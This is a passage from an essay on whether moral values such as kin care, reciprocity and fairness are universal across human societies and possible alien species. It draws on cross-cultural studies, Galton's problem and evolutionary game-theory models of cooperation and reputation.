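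Intentions mattered much more to moral judgements in some societies than in others, and in some they made no difference. Villagers on Yasawa, in Fiji, rated deliberate and accidental acts much the same. This may be because in parts of the Pacific it is improper to speculate about other people's reasons. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on intentions familiar from industrial societies may be a fairly recent cultural norm rather than an inherent part of human moral judgement.

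The anthropologist Dan Sperber disagreed in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*. He noted that the Yasawans had judged all the acts equally mildly, and suggested they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of a five-point scale. He also doubted that phrases such as "bad person" and "on purpose" mean the same thing in ten languages. Clark Barrett replied that some or even all of the variation might come from differences in how people understood the stories, and that explaining it would take years of further work. The experiment showed that people's answers vary, but this may not reflect differences in their moral judgements.

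In Madagascar, people believe that incest brings catastrophe even when the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community must repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that the same people clearly distinguish deliberate wrongs from accidental ones, including incest. People there consider both who is to blame and what such a breach would do to society. An outsider who asked only about the consequences might conclude that they ignored intentions.

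A pattern of moral judgement can be universal among humans without being a value anyone would want to defend. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people judged a wrong less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if an authority had approved of it.

Economists have studied what people do as well as what they say. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. If the stranger accepts, both keep their shares, but if the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish stranger would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer would offer as little as possible. Students usually offer half, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports results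 from this and similar games in 15 small-scale societies: three of foragers, six of slash-and-burn farmers, four of nomadic herders and two of settled farmers.

People were not completely selfish in any of the societies, but their behavior varied much more between societies than it does between groups of students. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to somewhat more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia. Among the Au and Gnau of New Guinea, where accepting a large gift creates an obligation, some players refused offers of more than half. Willingness to give something up for others therefore seems to be universal, although people do not split the money evenly everywhere.

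Henrich and colleagues could partly explain the differences. Players were more generous and cooperative in societies that traded more in markets and where people gained more from working together in everyday life. Age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict what individuals did. Results like this support the conditional claim that a norm of sharing with strangers tends to develop where people regularly gain by dealing with them. The claim could apply beyond humans, but all the evidence for it comes from human players. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* discusses some doubt about what these games measure. Someone who offers half may care about fairness, fear a refusal or be following a local custom about gifts.

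### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a statistical comparison of marriage customs in about 350 peoples. Francis Galton asked how many of these cases were independent, since some peoples might have copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from shared ancestors. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce the problem of shared history between societies, but they acknowledge that the problem remains. Of the eleven societies they list as Circum-Mediterranean, seven are mainly Muslim (the Hausa, Kanuri, Kurds, Libyan Bedouin, Shluh, Somali and Wolof) and four are mainly Christian. Both religions forbid theft and require children to honour their parents, and they share much of their early history. If all eleven societies condemn theft, their agreement may be closer to one independent observation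 than to eleven.

Statisticians can express the loss of information as an effective sample size. Suppose we score n societies on how strongly they hold a value, and each score has variance σ² (a measure of how widely scores are spread). If the societies are independent, the variance of their average is σ²/n. If instead every pair of societies has a correlation r, it is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The n related societies therefore tell us as much about the average as this number of independent ones:

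n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between societies | 60 societies are worth | 256 societies are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 256 | none |
| 0.01 | 38 | 72 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.99 | 2 |

If the correlation between societies is 0.5, sixty societies provide about as much information as two independent ones, and adding another 196 makes almost no difference. Even if the correlation is only 0.1, we can get no more information than ten independent societies would provide, however many we study. These correlations are only illustrations. Real ones would be higher between neighbours than between distant peoples, and we cannot estimate them from the survey because hardly anything in it varied.

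### The Americas and Eurasia

One way around Galton's problem is to compare peoples who had no contact. The ancestors of Native Americans arrived from Asia at least 15,000 years ago, and rising seas later covered the land between Siberia and Alaska. People continued to cross the Bering Strait, and Norse sailors reached Newfoundland about a thousand years ago. But as far as anyone knows, the civilisations of Mexico and Peru developed without influence from Europe, Asia or Africa.

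Both populations could have inherited values as old as care for children, so sharing them is weak evidence that each developed them independently. Better evidence comes from rules about things that neither population had when they separated, such as large markets. Hernán Cortés reported in a letter of 1520 that officials in the great market of the Aztec capital inspected sellers' measures and broke any that were false. The Hebrew Bible also demands honest weights and measures. People on both sides of the Atlantic probably invented this rule separately.

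Societies in the two hemispheres also separately developed hereditary nobility, slavery and human sacrifice. If separate development is evidence that honest trade comes naturally to large human societies, it is equally good evidence that ranking and enslaving people comes naturally to them.

This natural experiment has other limits. Nearly all descriptions of American societies date from after the conquest, when missionaries and colonial governments had already begun to change them. Cortés was a conqueror writing to his king. The modern survey is even less useful here, because the average publication date of its sources is 1961. Its South American societies also include the Saramaka, whose ancestors were Africans who escaped from slavery in Suriname. At best, the comparison provides two histories of the same species.

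### Why more societies do not add species

The same mathematics shows why human societies, however many we study, count as one case when the question is about intelligent species. Suppose a society's score is the sum of a part common to its whole species, which has variance S² across species, and a part specific to the society, with variance C². The average over n human societies then has variance S² + C²/n. Each extra society reduces C²/n, but nothing we learn about humans reduces S².

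In this model, the correlation between two societies of the same species is S²/(S² + C²), which is 0.5 if the two parts vary equally. In that case, as the table shows, sixty human societies tell us about as much about intelligent species in general as one society from each of two species would. Even perfect knowledge of every human society that ever existed would tell us exactly what humans value but still leave us with a sample of one intelligent species.

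The philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives the example of whales in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (2014). Whales have horizontal tail flukes because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down, while fish, which swim in the same oceans, have vertical tails. A biologist who knew only whales could examine every whale alive, find horizontal flukes on all of them and conclude that swimming requires them. Seeing a single fish would correct the mistake, which studying more whales could not do. Human agreement about fairness may likewise come from shared ancestry rather than necessity, and studying more human societies could not show whether it does.

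We can learn more from human disagreement. If even one human society lacks a value, then a community can have language, culture and the ability to reason without holding that value.

### Brandt and the Hopi

A society with different moral values would be most informative if its members had the same factual beliefs as everyone else and reasoned just as well. Philosophers call a moral disagreement that survives under those conditions a brute disagreement. Many apparent moral disagreements are not brute. For example, people who kill a supposed witch may share our view of murder but have false beliefs about what witches can do.

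The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a real case among the Hopi of Arizona and reported the results in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children sometimes caught birds and played with them on a string, so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Hopi adults did not think this seriously wrong, but Brandt expected most other Americans to object. He then looked for a factual belief that might explain the difference, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or that animals are rewarded after death. He found none, and the Hopi seemed, if anything, to regard animals as closer to humans than white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups probably had a basic difference in attitude.

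Michele Moody-Adams objected in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that it is extremely hard to establish that two peoples understand an act in the same way. A belief that Brandt never thought to ask about might explain the whole apparent disagreement. Her doubt is reasonable, but it applies to agreement as well. If the Hopi and other Americans may have meant different things by hurting a bird, sixty societies may also mean different things by respecting property.

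How deep the difference went is also uncertain. Both groups may have disapproved of cruelty but disagreed about how much a bird's suffering matters. That would still be a moral disagreement. Curry and colleagues included the Hopi among their sixty societies, but they could not have detected this disagreement because none of their seven values concerns animals.

Brandt's study is suggestive evidence, from one people and one investigator, that humans who agree on the facts can disagree about whose suffering counts. If they can, we have less reason to expect a species with a different evolutionary history to agree with us.

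### Are societies converging on the truth?

Moral disagreements that exist at one time might still disappear later. Michael Huemer, a moral realist, argued in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016) that societies have been converging for centuries on liberal values, meaning respect for the equal moral status and dignity of persons, and opposition to needless violence and coercion. Governments have abolished slavery, given women the vote and largely given up torture as a legal punishment. Many countries have moved in the same direction on many separate issues. Genes could not have changed fast enough to cause this, and calling it cultural change does not explain the direction. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people are gradually discovering moral truths.

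This resembles Sidgwick's suggestion that a superior bee would look for a milder solution than killing its brothers. If Huemer is right, other intelligent species might reach liberal values too, given enough time to think.

Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, accepts the trend toward liberal values but offers two other causes. Many people support these values out of self-interest, and people find it easier to empathise with others as their societies become richer and better at suppressing violence. Neither process requires people to detect a moral truth, so he concludes that convergence on liberalism is not evidence for or against moral realism.

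Self-interest explains why people without votes demanded them, but not why so many British people who had never met a slave signed petitions against slavery. Cofnas's explanation relies on empathy in such cases. Huemer could reply that empathy is how people come to notice that a stranger's suffering matters, in which case the two explanations are compatible. They still lead to different expectations about other species. If careful reasoning is enough, any intelligent species might become liberal, but if the trend depends on empathy, a species with little of it might reason just as carefully without ever becoming liberal.

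In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argues that values depend on how a society obtains its energy. Foragers tend to be fairly equal, farming societies accept kings, nobles and slaves because hierarchy helps them organise labour, and industrial societies do better with free and mobile workers. On this account, the rise of farming made values less liberal for thousands of years. Cofnas also believes, following the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, that coalitions of ordinary members controlled early human bands and made rules for the common good. If both are right, the trend Huemer describes partly reverses an earlier change, and this pattern is hard to explain as steady progress towards the truth.

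Galton's problem applies to trends as well. European empires, missionaries, trade and international organisations spread liberal ideas around the world, often backed by money or military force. If a hundred countries adopted similar laws within two centuries, they therefore can't be counted as a hundred independent cases.

### Was the abolition of slavery contingent?

The end of legal slavery is probably the clearest example of the trend. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was far from inevitable. Slavery had been common in agricultural civilisations for thousands of years, and most moral thinkers had accepted it. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, when its sugar colonies were still profitable, which suggests that slavery did not end because it had become unprofitable. When Parliament freed most of the empire's slaves in the 1830s,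 it paid their owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The navy also spent decades intercepting other countries' slave ships.

If economics did not force the change, the campaign mattered more. MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who traced the British movement to a small number of activists, many of them Quakers, and to unusual political circumstances. The loss of the American colonies, for example, made Britons anxious to prove their country's moral worth. Many other countries then abolished slavery under British pressure or by following Britain's example, so their decisions are weak evidence that abolition would have happened anyway. Industrial economies can also use forced labour, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did on an enormous scale.

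Other evidence suggests that abolition may not have depended on the British campaign. Historians dispute how far economic change weakened slavery, and some, following Eric Williams, think it mattered more than the campaigners did. Enslaved people in Haiti ended slavery there through a revolution that began in 1791, before Parliament acted. The idea of restricting slavery also arose in China, where the emperor Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves in AD 9, although he withdrew the ban three years later. If objections to slavery arise repeatedly, a successful movement might eventually have appeared in another country.

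We cannot rerun history to test MacAskill's claim. But the claim concerns a single species whose biology hardly changed during the period, so if he is right, differences in history alone can determine whether an intelligent species rejects slavery. Huemer could still say that a species that kept slavery was mistaken, though he could no longer expect every species that reasoned well and grew rich to correct the mistake.

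## Models of why moral behaviour benefits organisms

Studying more human societies still leaves us with only one intelligent species, but some reasons for cooperating may not depend on being human. Mathematical models can test this because their players need no human features. A player could be an ape or a bacterium, as long as successful behaviour becomes more common over time.

The biological benefit argument uses reasons of this kind to support a cross-species universal:

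1. Any intelligent species will have evolved by natural selection, and its ancestors will have lived in groups.
2. In any such group, individuals who help kin, return favours and divide goods fairly leave more offspring than those who do not.
3. Behaviour with this advantage spreads, through genes or through imitation.
4. Once members of the species can reflect and talk, they come to value the behaviour that spread.

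Therefore, all or nearly all intelligent species value helping kin, returning favours and dividing goods fairly.

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) defends a very broad version, in which a change that makes any evolving entity more cooperative and considerate will often help it survive, whether it is an organism, a society or an AI system. Most of the mathematics concerns the second step of the argument. It supports a weaker claim than "in any such group", namely that cooperative behaviour is beneficial under certain conditions, which we can often state exactly.

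### Helping relatives

A gene can spread by causing its bearer to help others who carry copies of it. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the conditions under which this happens. Suppose an individual gives up c offspring so that a relative can have b more. A gene for such help is favoured if rb > c, where r is their relatedness, the probability that the relative has inherited the same copy of a gene from a recent common ancestor. This probability is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

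The derivation is easiest for an organism with one copy of each gene. Let q be the share of the population that carries the helping gene. The relative has the helper's version by descent with probability r, and otherwise carries the gene with the same probability as anyone else, q. The total is r + (1 − r)q. Each act of help therefore adds b[r + (1 − r)q] copies of the gene through the relative and removes c copies through the helper. It also changes the number of offspring in the population by b − c. The gene becomes more common only if its gain in copies is more than its existing share of that change:

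b[r + (1 − r)q] − c > q(b − c)

This simplifies to (1 − q)(rb − c) > 0. As long as some individuals lack the gene, 1 − q is positive, so the condition is rb > c, which biologists call Hamilton's rule.

Suppose helping a sibling adds 3 to the sibling's expected number of offspring and subtracts 1 from the helper's (b = 3, c = 1). A gene for helping full siblings then spreads, because 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 is more than 1, but a gene for helping half-siblings does not, because 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 is less than 1. The derivation of this rule, known as Hamilton's rule, doesn't assume brains or feelings, so the rule should hold wherever organisms inherit their traits.

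The behaviour that Hamilton's rule favours depends on how a species breeds. In bees, ants and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker whose mother mated only once is related by 3/4 to her sisters but only 1/4 to her brothers. With the other values in the rule unchanged, she should help a sister (2.25 is more than 1) and not a brother (0.75 is less). Honeybee queens mate with many males, which changes these figures and helps to explain why workers destroy one another's eggs. Darwin's hive therefore fits the rule as well as a human family does. If members of a species released their eggs into the sea and never met their relatives, r would be close to 0 between neighbours, and the rule would not favour helping them. The inequality may be universal, but care for kin follows from it only where relatives live near each other or can recognise each other.

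### Returning favours

Unrelated individuals can also gain by helping each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to help the other. A player who helps loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. If both help, each gains 2 points, and if neither does, each gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player ends up 1 point better off by refusing, so two selfish players who meet once will both refuse, although each would get more if both helped.

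Now suppose they may meet again. After each round there is a probability w of another, so the expected number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + ..., which adds up to 1/(1 − w). One player uses a strategy called tit for tat: help in the first round, then copy whatever the partner did last time. A partner who always helps this player can expect (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A partner who always refuses gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good if

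(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b

Multiplying out gives b − c ≥ b − wb, so w ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round has to be at least 1/3. If that chance is 1/2, a helper expects 4 and a refuser 3. If it is 1/4, the helper expects about 2.7 and the refuser still gets 3. A cheat who alternates between refusing and helping also gains only when w is below c/b.

This threshold resembles Hamilton's rule, r > c/b. In both cases, enough of the benefit must return, either to copies of the helper's genes or to the helper itself. Reciprocity needs players who can recognise a partner, remember what it did and expect to meet it again. Many animals might meet those conditions.

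Animals can also be expected to gain more than they lose by sharing food, because sharing insures them against hunger, as Binmore points out in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007). Vallstrom illustrates this with two equally skilled foragers who are lucky on different days. The one with a large catch has more than she can use, so she loses little by giving some away and may save the other's life. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters of large game succeeded on average once in 37 hunting days during the wet season. Any species with an unreliable food supply could face the same problem, unless its members could store enough to survive alone.

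However, a population in which nobody helps is also stable. A single tit-for-tat player in it loses 1 to each new partner and never gets it back. Reciprocity can start if the first tit-for-tat players sometimes meet each other. With w = 0.9, two of them earn 20 each over an average partnership, so the strategy can spread even if only about 5% of their partnerships are with each other. But the condition w ≥ c/b does not guarantee that these players will meet that often.

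### Unfair arrangements that last

Repeated meetings can support equality, but they can also support many other arrangements. According to the folk theorem of game theory, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium if the players are likely enough to meet again and each gets more than they could secure without the other's cooperation. In an equilibrium, no player would gain by being the only one to change their behaviour.

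Suppose a subordinate player helps in every round, while a dominant one helps only in every second round. If either breaks this pattern, both stop helping for good. With the same benefit of 3 and cost of 1, the subordinate alternately gains 2 and loses 1, an average gain of 0.5 a round, while the dominant player averages 2.5. The subordinate would like a better deal, but if she refused to help, she would get at most a single gain of 3, in a round when the dominant player helped, and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another round is at least about 0.77, she does at least as well by continuing to help. When both players expect a very long relationship, the dominant one can help in little more than a third of the rounds and the subordinate will still do better by helping than by refusing.

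The fact that reciprocity benefits both sides does not show that a species will arrive at fair terms. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises the British economist Ken Binmore's account of how people reach them. He thinks lasting social conventions are equilibria of a repeated "game of life". Competition between groups tends to remove the wasteful equilibria, and people use norms of fairness to choose among those that remain. To judge what is fair, they implicitly work out what they would agree to if their identities were about to be reassigned at random.

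In the example, competition between groups would favour equality, because the equal arrangement produces a total of 4 per round and the unequal one only 3. But if the dominant player helped every time and then demanded part of the subordinate's gains, the total would again be 4, and groups with this custom would be as productive as fair ones. Something other than productivity would then have to favour fairness. Among humans, this might be Binmore's imagined reassignment of identities, but another species could divide the gains by age, rank or fighting ability.

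### Dividing a cake

The American philosopher Brian Skyrms asked why evolution might favour equal division in particular. In the game he used, two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing the other's demand. Neither has a special claim to the cake. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Suppose players can demand only 1/3 (modest), 1/2 (fair) or 2/3 (greedy). They meet at random, and demands that earn more than average become more common. The table shows the average share each kind of player gets in two populations.

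| Demand | Everyone else is fair | Half are greedy and half modest |
|---|---|---|
| Modest (1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair (1/2) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Greedy (2/3) | 0 | 1/3 |

In the fair population, a modest newcomer leaves some cake uneaten and a greedy one always asks for too much. Both newcomers do worse than the fair players, so fair division is stable.

The mixed population, half modest and half greedy, is also stable. Modest players always get 1/3. Greedy players get 2/3 from modest players and nothing from each other, which also averages 1/3. If the greedy share rose to 60%, their average would fall to 2/3 × 0.4, or about 0.27, and their share would shrink again. A fair newcomer would get 1/2 from modest players and nothing from greedy ones, an average of 1/4, so fairness cannot spread. The population stays this way even though it wastes a third of its cake and everyone would be better off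 if all were fair.

The state a population reaches depends on where it starts. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) simulated a finer version of the game, in which players divide ten dimes. They ran it 100,000 times, each time starting from a random mixture of demands. Fair division took over in 62,209 runs. In another 27,469, the population settled into a mixture of players demanding four dimes and players demanding six, and in nearly all the rest the split was even more unequal. With larger or smaller units of money, fair division took over in between 57% and 63% of runs.

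These figures give the share of starting points that lead to fairness if every starting mixture is equally likely. Nobody knows how real species start, so the figures don't provide an estimate that about 60% of intelligent species are fair.

A population can leave an unfair mixture if players occasionally try a different demand at random. The economist Peyton Young proved that if such experiments are rare enough, a population will spend almost all its time at fair division in the very long run. But reaching fair division may take an enormous amount of time. In the mixture of fours and sixes, a third of the players demand six. Players who demand five do better than those who demand four only when fewer than a fifth demand six. In a population of 10,000, about 1,334 of the players who demand six would have to switch to demanding five at the same time.

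In a model by Alexander and Skyrms, fair division spread much faster. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each bargained with its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. Fair division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after an average of about sixteen generations. The exceptions all began with fewer than seventeen fair players. When players instead got new random neighbours in each generation, fair division took over only about 70% of the time, so the fixed neighbourhoods accounted for the higher rate.

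We can see why at the edge of a cluster of fair players. A greedy player there faces three fair neighbours and gets nothing from them. Even if its other five neighbours are all modest, it earns only 30 dimes. The fair player opposite earns 35, with 25 from the five fair players around it and 10 from two modest ones across the edge. The greedy player's neighbours therefore have a higher earner to copy, and the cluster grows.

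### Who meets whom

Neighbourhoods help fair players because they make players more likely to meet others of their own type. Skyrms had earlier studied this effect directly by adding a correlation e, so that a player whose type makes up a share p of the population meets its own type with probability p + e(1 − p). When e was 0.2 or more, almost every starting point led to fairness rather than to the unfair mixture.

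D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why anyone should expect this correlation. Fair players have a reason to seek each other out, but modest players get 1/3 from everyone, so it doesn't matter whom they meet. Greedy players get nothing from each other, so they should avoid each other if they can recognise their own type. D'Arms and colleagues ran simulations in which each type followed its own interest, and the unfair mixture reappeared.

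In every version below, the greedy and modest players in the mixture get 1/3 each, so a fair newcomer has to earn more than 1/3 to spread.

| Who seeks or avoids their own kind (by 0.2) | Greedy share of the mixture | A fair newcomer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 0.25 |
| All three types seek it | 37.5% | 0.35 |
| Only fair players seek it | 50% | 0.30 |
| Fair players seek it and greedy players avoid it | 62.5% | 0.25 |

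Fair newcomers succeed only when greedy players also tend to meet each other, which is against the greedy players' own interest. In the simulations, letting greedy players avoid one another made the set of starting points that led to the unfair mixture about 67% larger than when only fair players were choosy. Reducing players' payoffs for time spent searching for partners enlarged this set by roughly another 13%.

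The grid results are a partial reply, since they explain correlation without relying on anyone's choice. Players who copy their neighbours end up surrounded by others like themselves. But this applies to creatures that stay in one place and imitate each other. A species whose members roamed widely and chose their partners shrewdly might be more likely to remain a mix of greedy and modest individuals. D'Arms and colleagues also said that if the model is as general as it looks, it should apply to carnivores sharing a kill. They had found no studies of this, but lions in nature documentaries do not seem to share equally.

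Equal division is also only a small part of what people mean by fairness. Skyrms's two players are in identical positions, whereas in most real disputes one person has worked harder or needs more. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* points out that most evolutionary models treat fairness as equality, so we do not know whether they can explain division in proportion to contribution. In its own model, individuals can choose their partners, and the share each receives depends on the alternatives available to them. This may explain why hard workers get more, but it also seems to give less to anyone with poor alternatives, whatever the reason.

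### Reputation

People often help strangers they will never meet again, which direct repayment cannot explain. Under indirect reciprocity, individuals decide whether to help someone based on how that person has treated others. If Ann helps Ben and Carl hears about it, Carl becomes more willing to help Ann. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this as the point where game theory begins to study moral behaviour, because the players need some idea of which acts are bad and what should happen to people who do them.

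The simplest rule is image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in the 1990s. Under this rule, players gain a good reputation by helping and a bad one by refusing. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theorists found this rule cannot keep cooperation stable when players sometimes fail to help by mistake. A player who refuses to help a cheat gets a bad reputation, so players do not benefit from telling cheats from honest players.

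Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa then searched for better rules. They combined 16 ways of acting with 256 ways of judging and tested all 4,096 pairs. Only eight combinations both produced a high level of cooperation and resisted invasion by players who acted differently. These "leading eight" agree on how to judge five of the eight situations an observer can face.

| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | What the donor does | Donor's new reputation |
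|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Helps | Good |
| Bad | Good | Helps | Good |
| Good | Good | Refuses | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Refuses | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuses | Good |
| Good | Bad | Helps | Depends on the rule |
| Bad | Bad | Helps | Depends on the rule |
| Bad | Bad | Refuses | Depends on the rule |

The three open cases have two possible answers each, which gives eight rules. Under all of them, wrongdoers can make up for what they did by helping someone good, and a good person can refuse to help a bad one without losing their reputation. These two features look very much like apology and justified punishment, and the search that found them assumed nothing about human psychology. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that when players can nearly always see each other's reputations, all eight rules are stable if players give the future a weight greater than c/b,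 the same ratio as in direct reciprocity.

The open cases all concern people with a bad reputation. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* explains that some of the eight rules approve of any help, while others, such as Stern Judging, discourage helping people with a bad reputation. Even if every intelligent species used one of the leading eight, they could still disagree about whether it is admirable to be kind to a wrongdoer.

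### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation. If observers judge for themselves, one mistake can lead to others. Suppose Dora wrongly believes that Carl is bad. When Ann helps Carl, other people approve, but under Stern Judging Dora thinks that Ann is bad too. Dora will then disapprove of the next person who helps Ann, and will refuse to help Ann, which may lead others to think that Dora is bad.

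Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight norms are no longer stable when players sometimes misperceive what others do. Even when one of them evolves, frequent errors may reduce cooperation considerably. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, still treated the stability of cooperation under private judgement as an open question and developed a new method for studying it.

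Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, studied populations between these extremes by dividing players into gossip groups, whose members share opinions with each other but not with outsiders. With a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and error rates of 2%, Stern Judging produced cooperation about 93% of the time in a single group. Splitting the population into two groups reduced this to 71%, although everybody still followed the same rule. Adding more groups reduced it further, until cooperation was no longer stable.

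Under Simple Standing, a more forgiving rule, anything a donor does to a bad recipient counts as good. This rule held up much better as the number of groups increased. But Stern Judging usually did better when groups that shared opinions internally were competing for members. When individuals relied entirely on their own judgement, Simple Standing did best and Stern Judging did poorly. So a rule's success depends partly on how information spreads. A species might come to condemn mercy towards wrongdoers if all its members could inspect the same record of past conduct, but might need to tolerate it if they relied on private impressions.

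Most of this research used a single game, in which a donor chooses whether to give something up to help another player. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) tested 1,048,576 combinations of rules for acting and judging in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, again assuming that everyone shares the same opinions. In the snowdrift game, a driver whose companion refuses to dig does better to clear the road alone than to stay stuck. In the stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but one who tries it alone catches nothing and would have done better to hunt hares.

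Peña and colleagues found 1,024 combinations that were both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of these, players in good standing help the good and refuse the bad, and observers approve of exactly the conduct that the population's strategy prescribes. They call this consistency and compare it to an absence of hypocrisy. If observers approve of something the residents do not do, newcomers who do it can earn good reputations at least as easily as the residents and collect the rewards. Only two of the leading eight are consistent. All eight are stable in every Prisoner's Dilemma, but players with other strategies can invade the remaining six in at least one of the other games.

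When errors are very rare, 256 of the 1,024 are stable in all three games. In these, players with a bad reputation make amends by helping whoever they meet, even someone else with a bad reputation. This matters in the snowdrift game, where two players with bad reputations stay stuck if both refuse to dig.

Another group of consistent rules works in almost the opposite way and resembles an honour culture. A player who has lost their good reputation regains it by refusing to help the next person they meet, and observers approve. Cheats do better than honest players under such a rule only if the recipient of help gains less than twice what the helper loses. For example, if the recipient gains 3 and the helper loses 1, someone who never helps gets 3 in one round, loses their good reputation, gets 0 in the next and then regains it. They average 1.5 per round, while honest players average 2.

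Two species could therefore both have stable, cooperative moral codes even if disgraced members apologise in one and retaliate in the other. If the result holds when opinions are private, dislike of hypocrisy would be a better candidate for a cross-species universal than apology or retaliation. It would require members of a species to judge others by the standard they follow themselves, but that standard could differ between species.

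### Cooperation within groups and hostility between them

The conditions that favour cooperation among neighbours often fail for strangers. Suppose a favour gives the recipient 3 units of benefit and takes 1 from the giver. Returning favours is then the better strategy only if the chance of dealing with the same individual again is above 1/3. If that chance is 0.9 within a group and 0.1 outside it, an organism does better by returning favours inside the group and cheating outsiders. Both habits follow from the same inequality, so a species could have both without inconsistency.

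Kessinger and colleagues found that groups can come to think badly of each other without any built-in prejudice. When two equal groups both used Stern Judging, each considered 97% of its own members good but only 47% of the other group's. This happened because each group made its own observations and mistakes, then condemned outsiders for helping people it had already judged bad. This also helps explain why Stern Judging competes so well, since its followers help each other and give little help to the rival group.

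In another model, willingness to make sacrifices for one's group spread together with willingness to attack outsiders. In 2007 the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated groups whose members could be generous or selfish towards each other, and tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Members who were both generous and hostile would risk their lives in wars for their group. Populations tended to settle either into peace, with mostly selfish and tolerant members, or into frequent war, with mostly generous and hostile ones.

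If the benefits of cooperation lead us to predict that other species would be kind to their own members, we should also take seriously the possibility that they would be hostile to everyone else. Whether hostility is beneficial depends on the conditions. Trade between groups makes future dealings more likely, and can make them likely enough that cooperating with outsiders is beneficial. This fits the finding by Henrich and colleagues that people in more market-oriented societies shared more with strangers.

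### From behaviour to values

A model that correctly predicts behaviour may not predict a moral value. Bacteria can satisfy Hamilton's rule, but they do not think they ought to help their relatives. An intelligent animal might return favours out of affection, a sense of duty or a calculation that cheating would harm its own interests. All three motives would produce the same payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only an animal with something like a sense of duty would think it wrong to cheat a partner it was sure never to meet again. D'Arms and colleagues similarly doubted that a tendency to demand half a cake amounts to a concept of justice.

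Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* addresses part of this gap by modelling preferences instead of fixed behaviour. Selfish players care only about their own share. Fair-minded players value their share less when the split is unequal, even if they get the larger part. If a cake of ten units splits into 7.5 and 2.5, for example, a fair-minded player might value the larger share at 6.25 and the smaller at 1.25. Players act on these preferences, but how many offspring they leave depends on how much cake they receive.

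In the model, players meet the same partner many times and learn from experience how much cake to demand. Fair-minded players end up with more cake on average than selfish ones, and under a wide range of assumptions their type takes over the population. So a dislike of inequality can spread because those who have it do better materially. This result depends on the players learning, and on some of them being fair-minded at the start. The model also compares only two types of player. A species might have other preferences that Torsell did not include, such as a liking for deference to age, and players with those preferences might do better still.

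A preference is also not a moral judgement. The philosopher Richard Joyce suggests that moral judgement evolved because people who believe they must cooperate are better at resisting short-term temptations to cheat. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* objects that the same reasoning would apply to many other temptations. An animal that is too lazy to store food for the winter may starve, yet nobody supposes that it needs a moral conscience to overcome its laziness. Joyce may still be right about humans, but if ordinary foresight or habit could curb the temptation to cheat equally well, another species might cooperate as well as we do without forming the idea of an obligation.

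### Conditions and goodness

The models support conditional claims of the kind Sober described. If relatives live together and helping does the helper little enough harm, genes for helping kin will spread. If partners are likely to meet again and can recognise cheats, reciprocity can last. These claims do not depend on human ancestry, which is an advance on counting human societies, but they don't show how many intelligent species meet the conditions. *Morality and evolution 2* (2014) mentions intelligent reptiles with hardly any social life, for whom cooperation might reduce the chance of survival. A species with language and cumulative culture could not be that solitary, but its members might still interact in ways that reward cheating.

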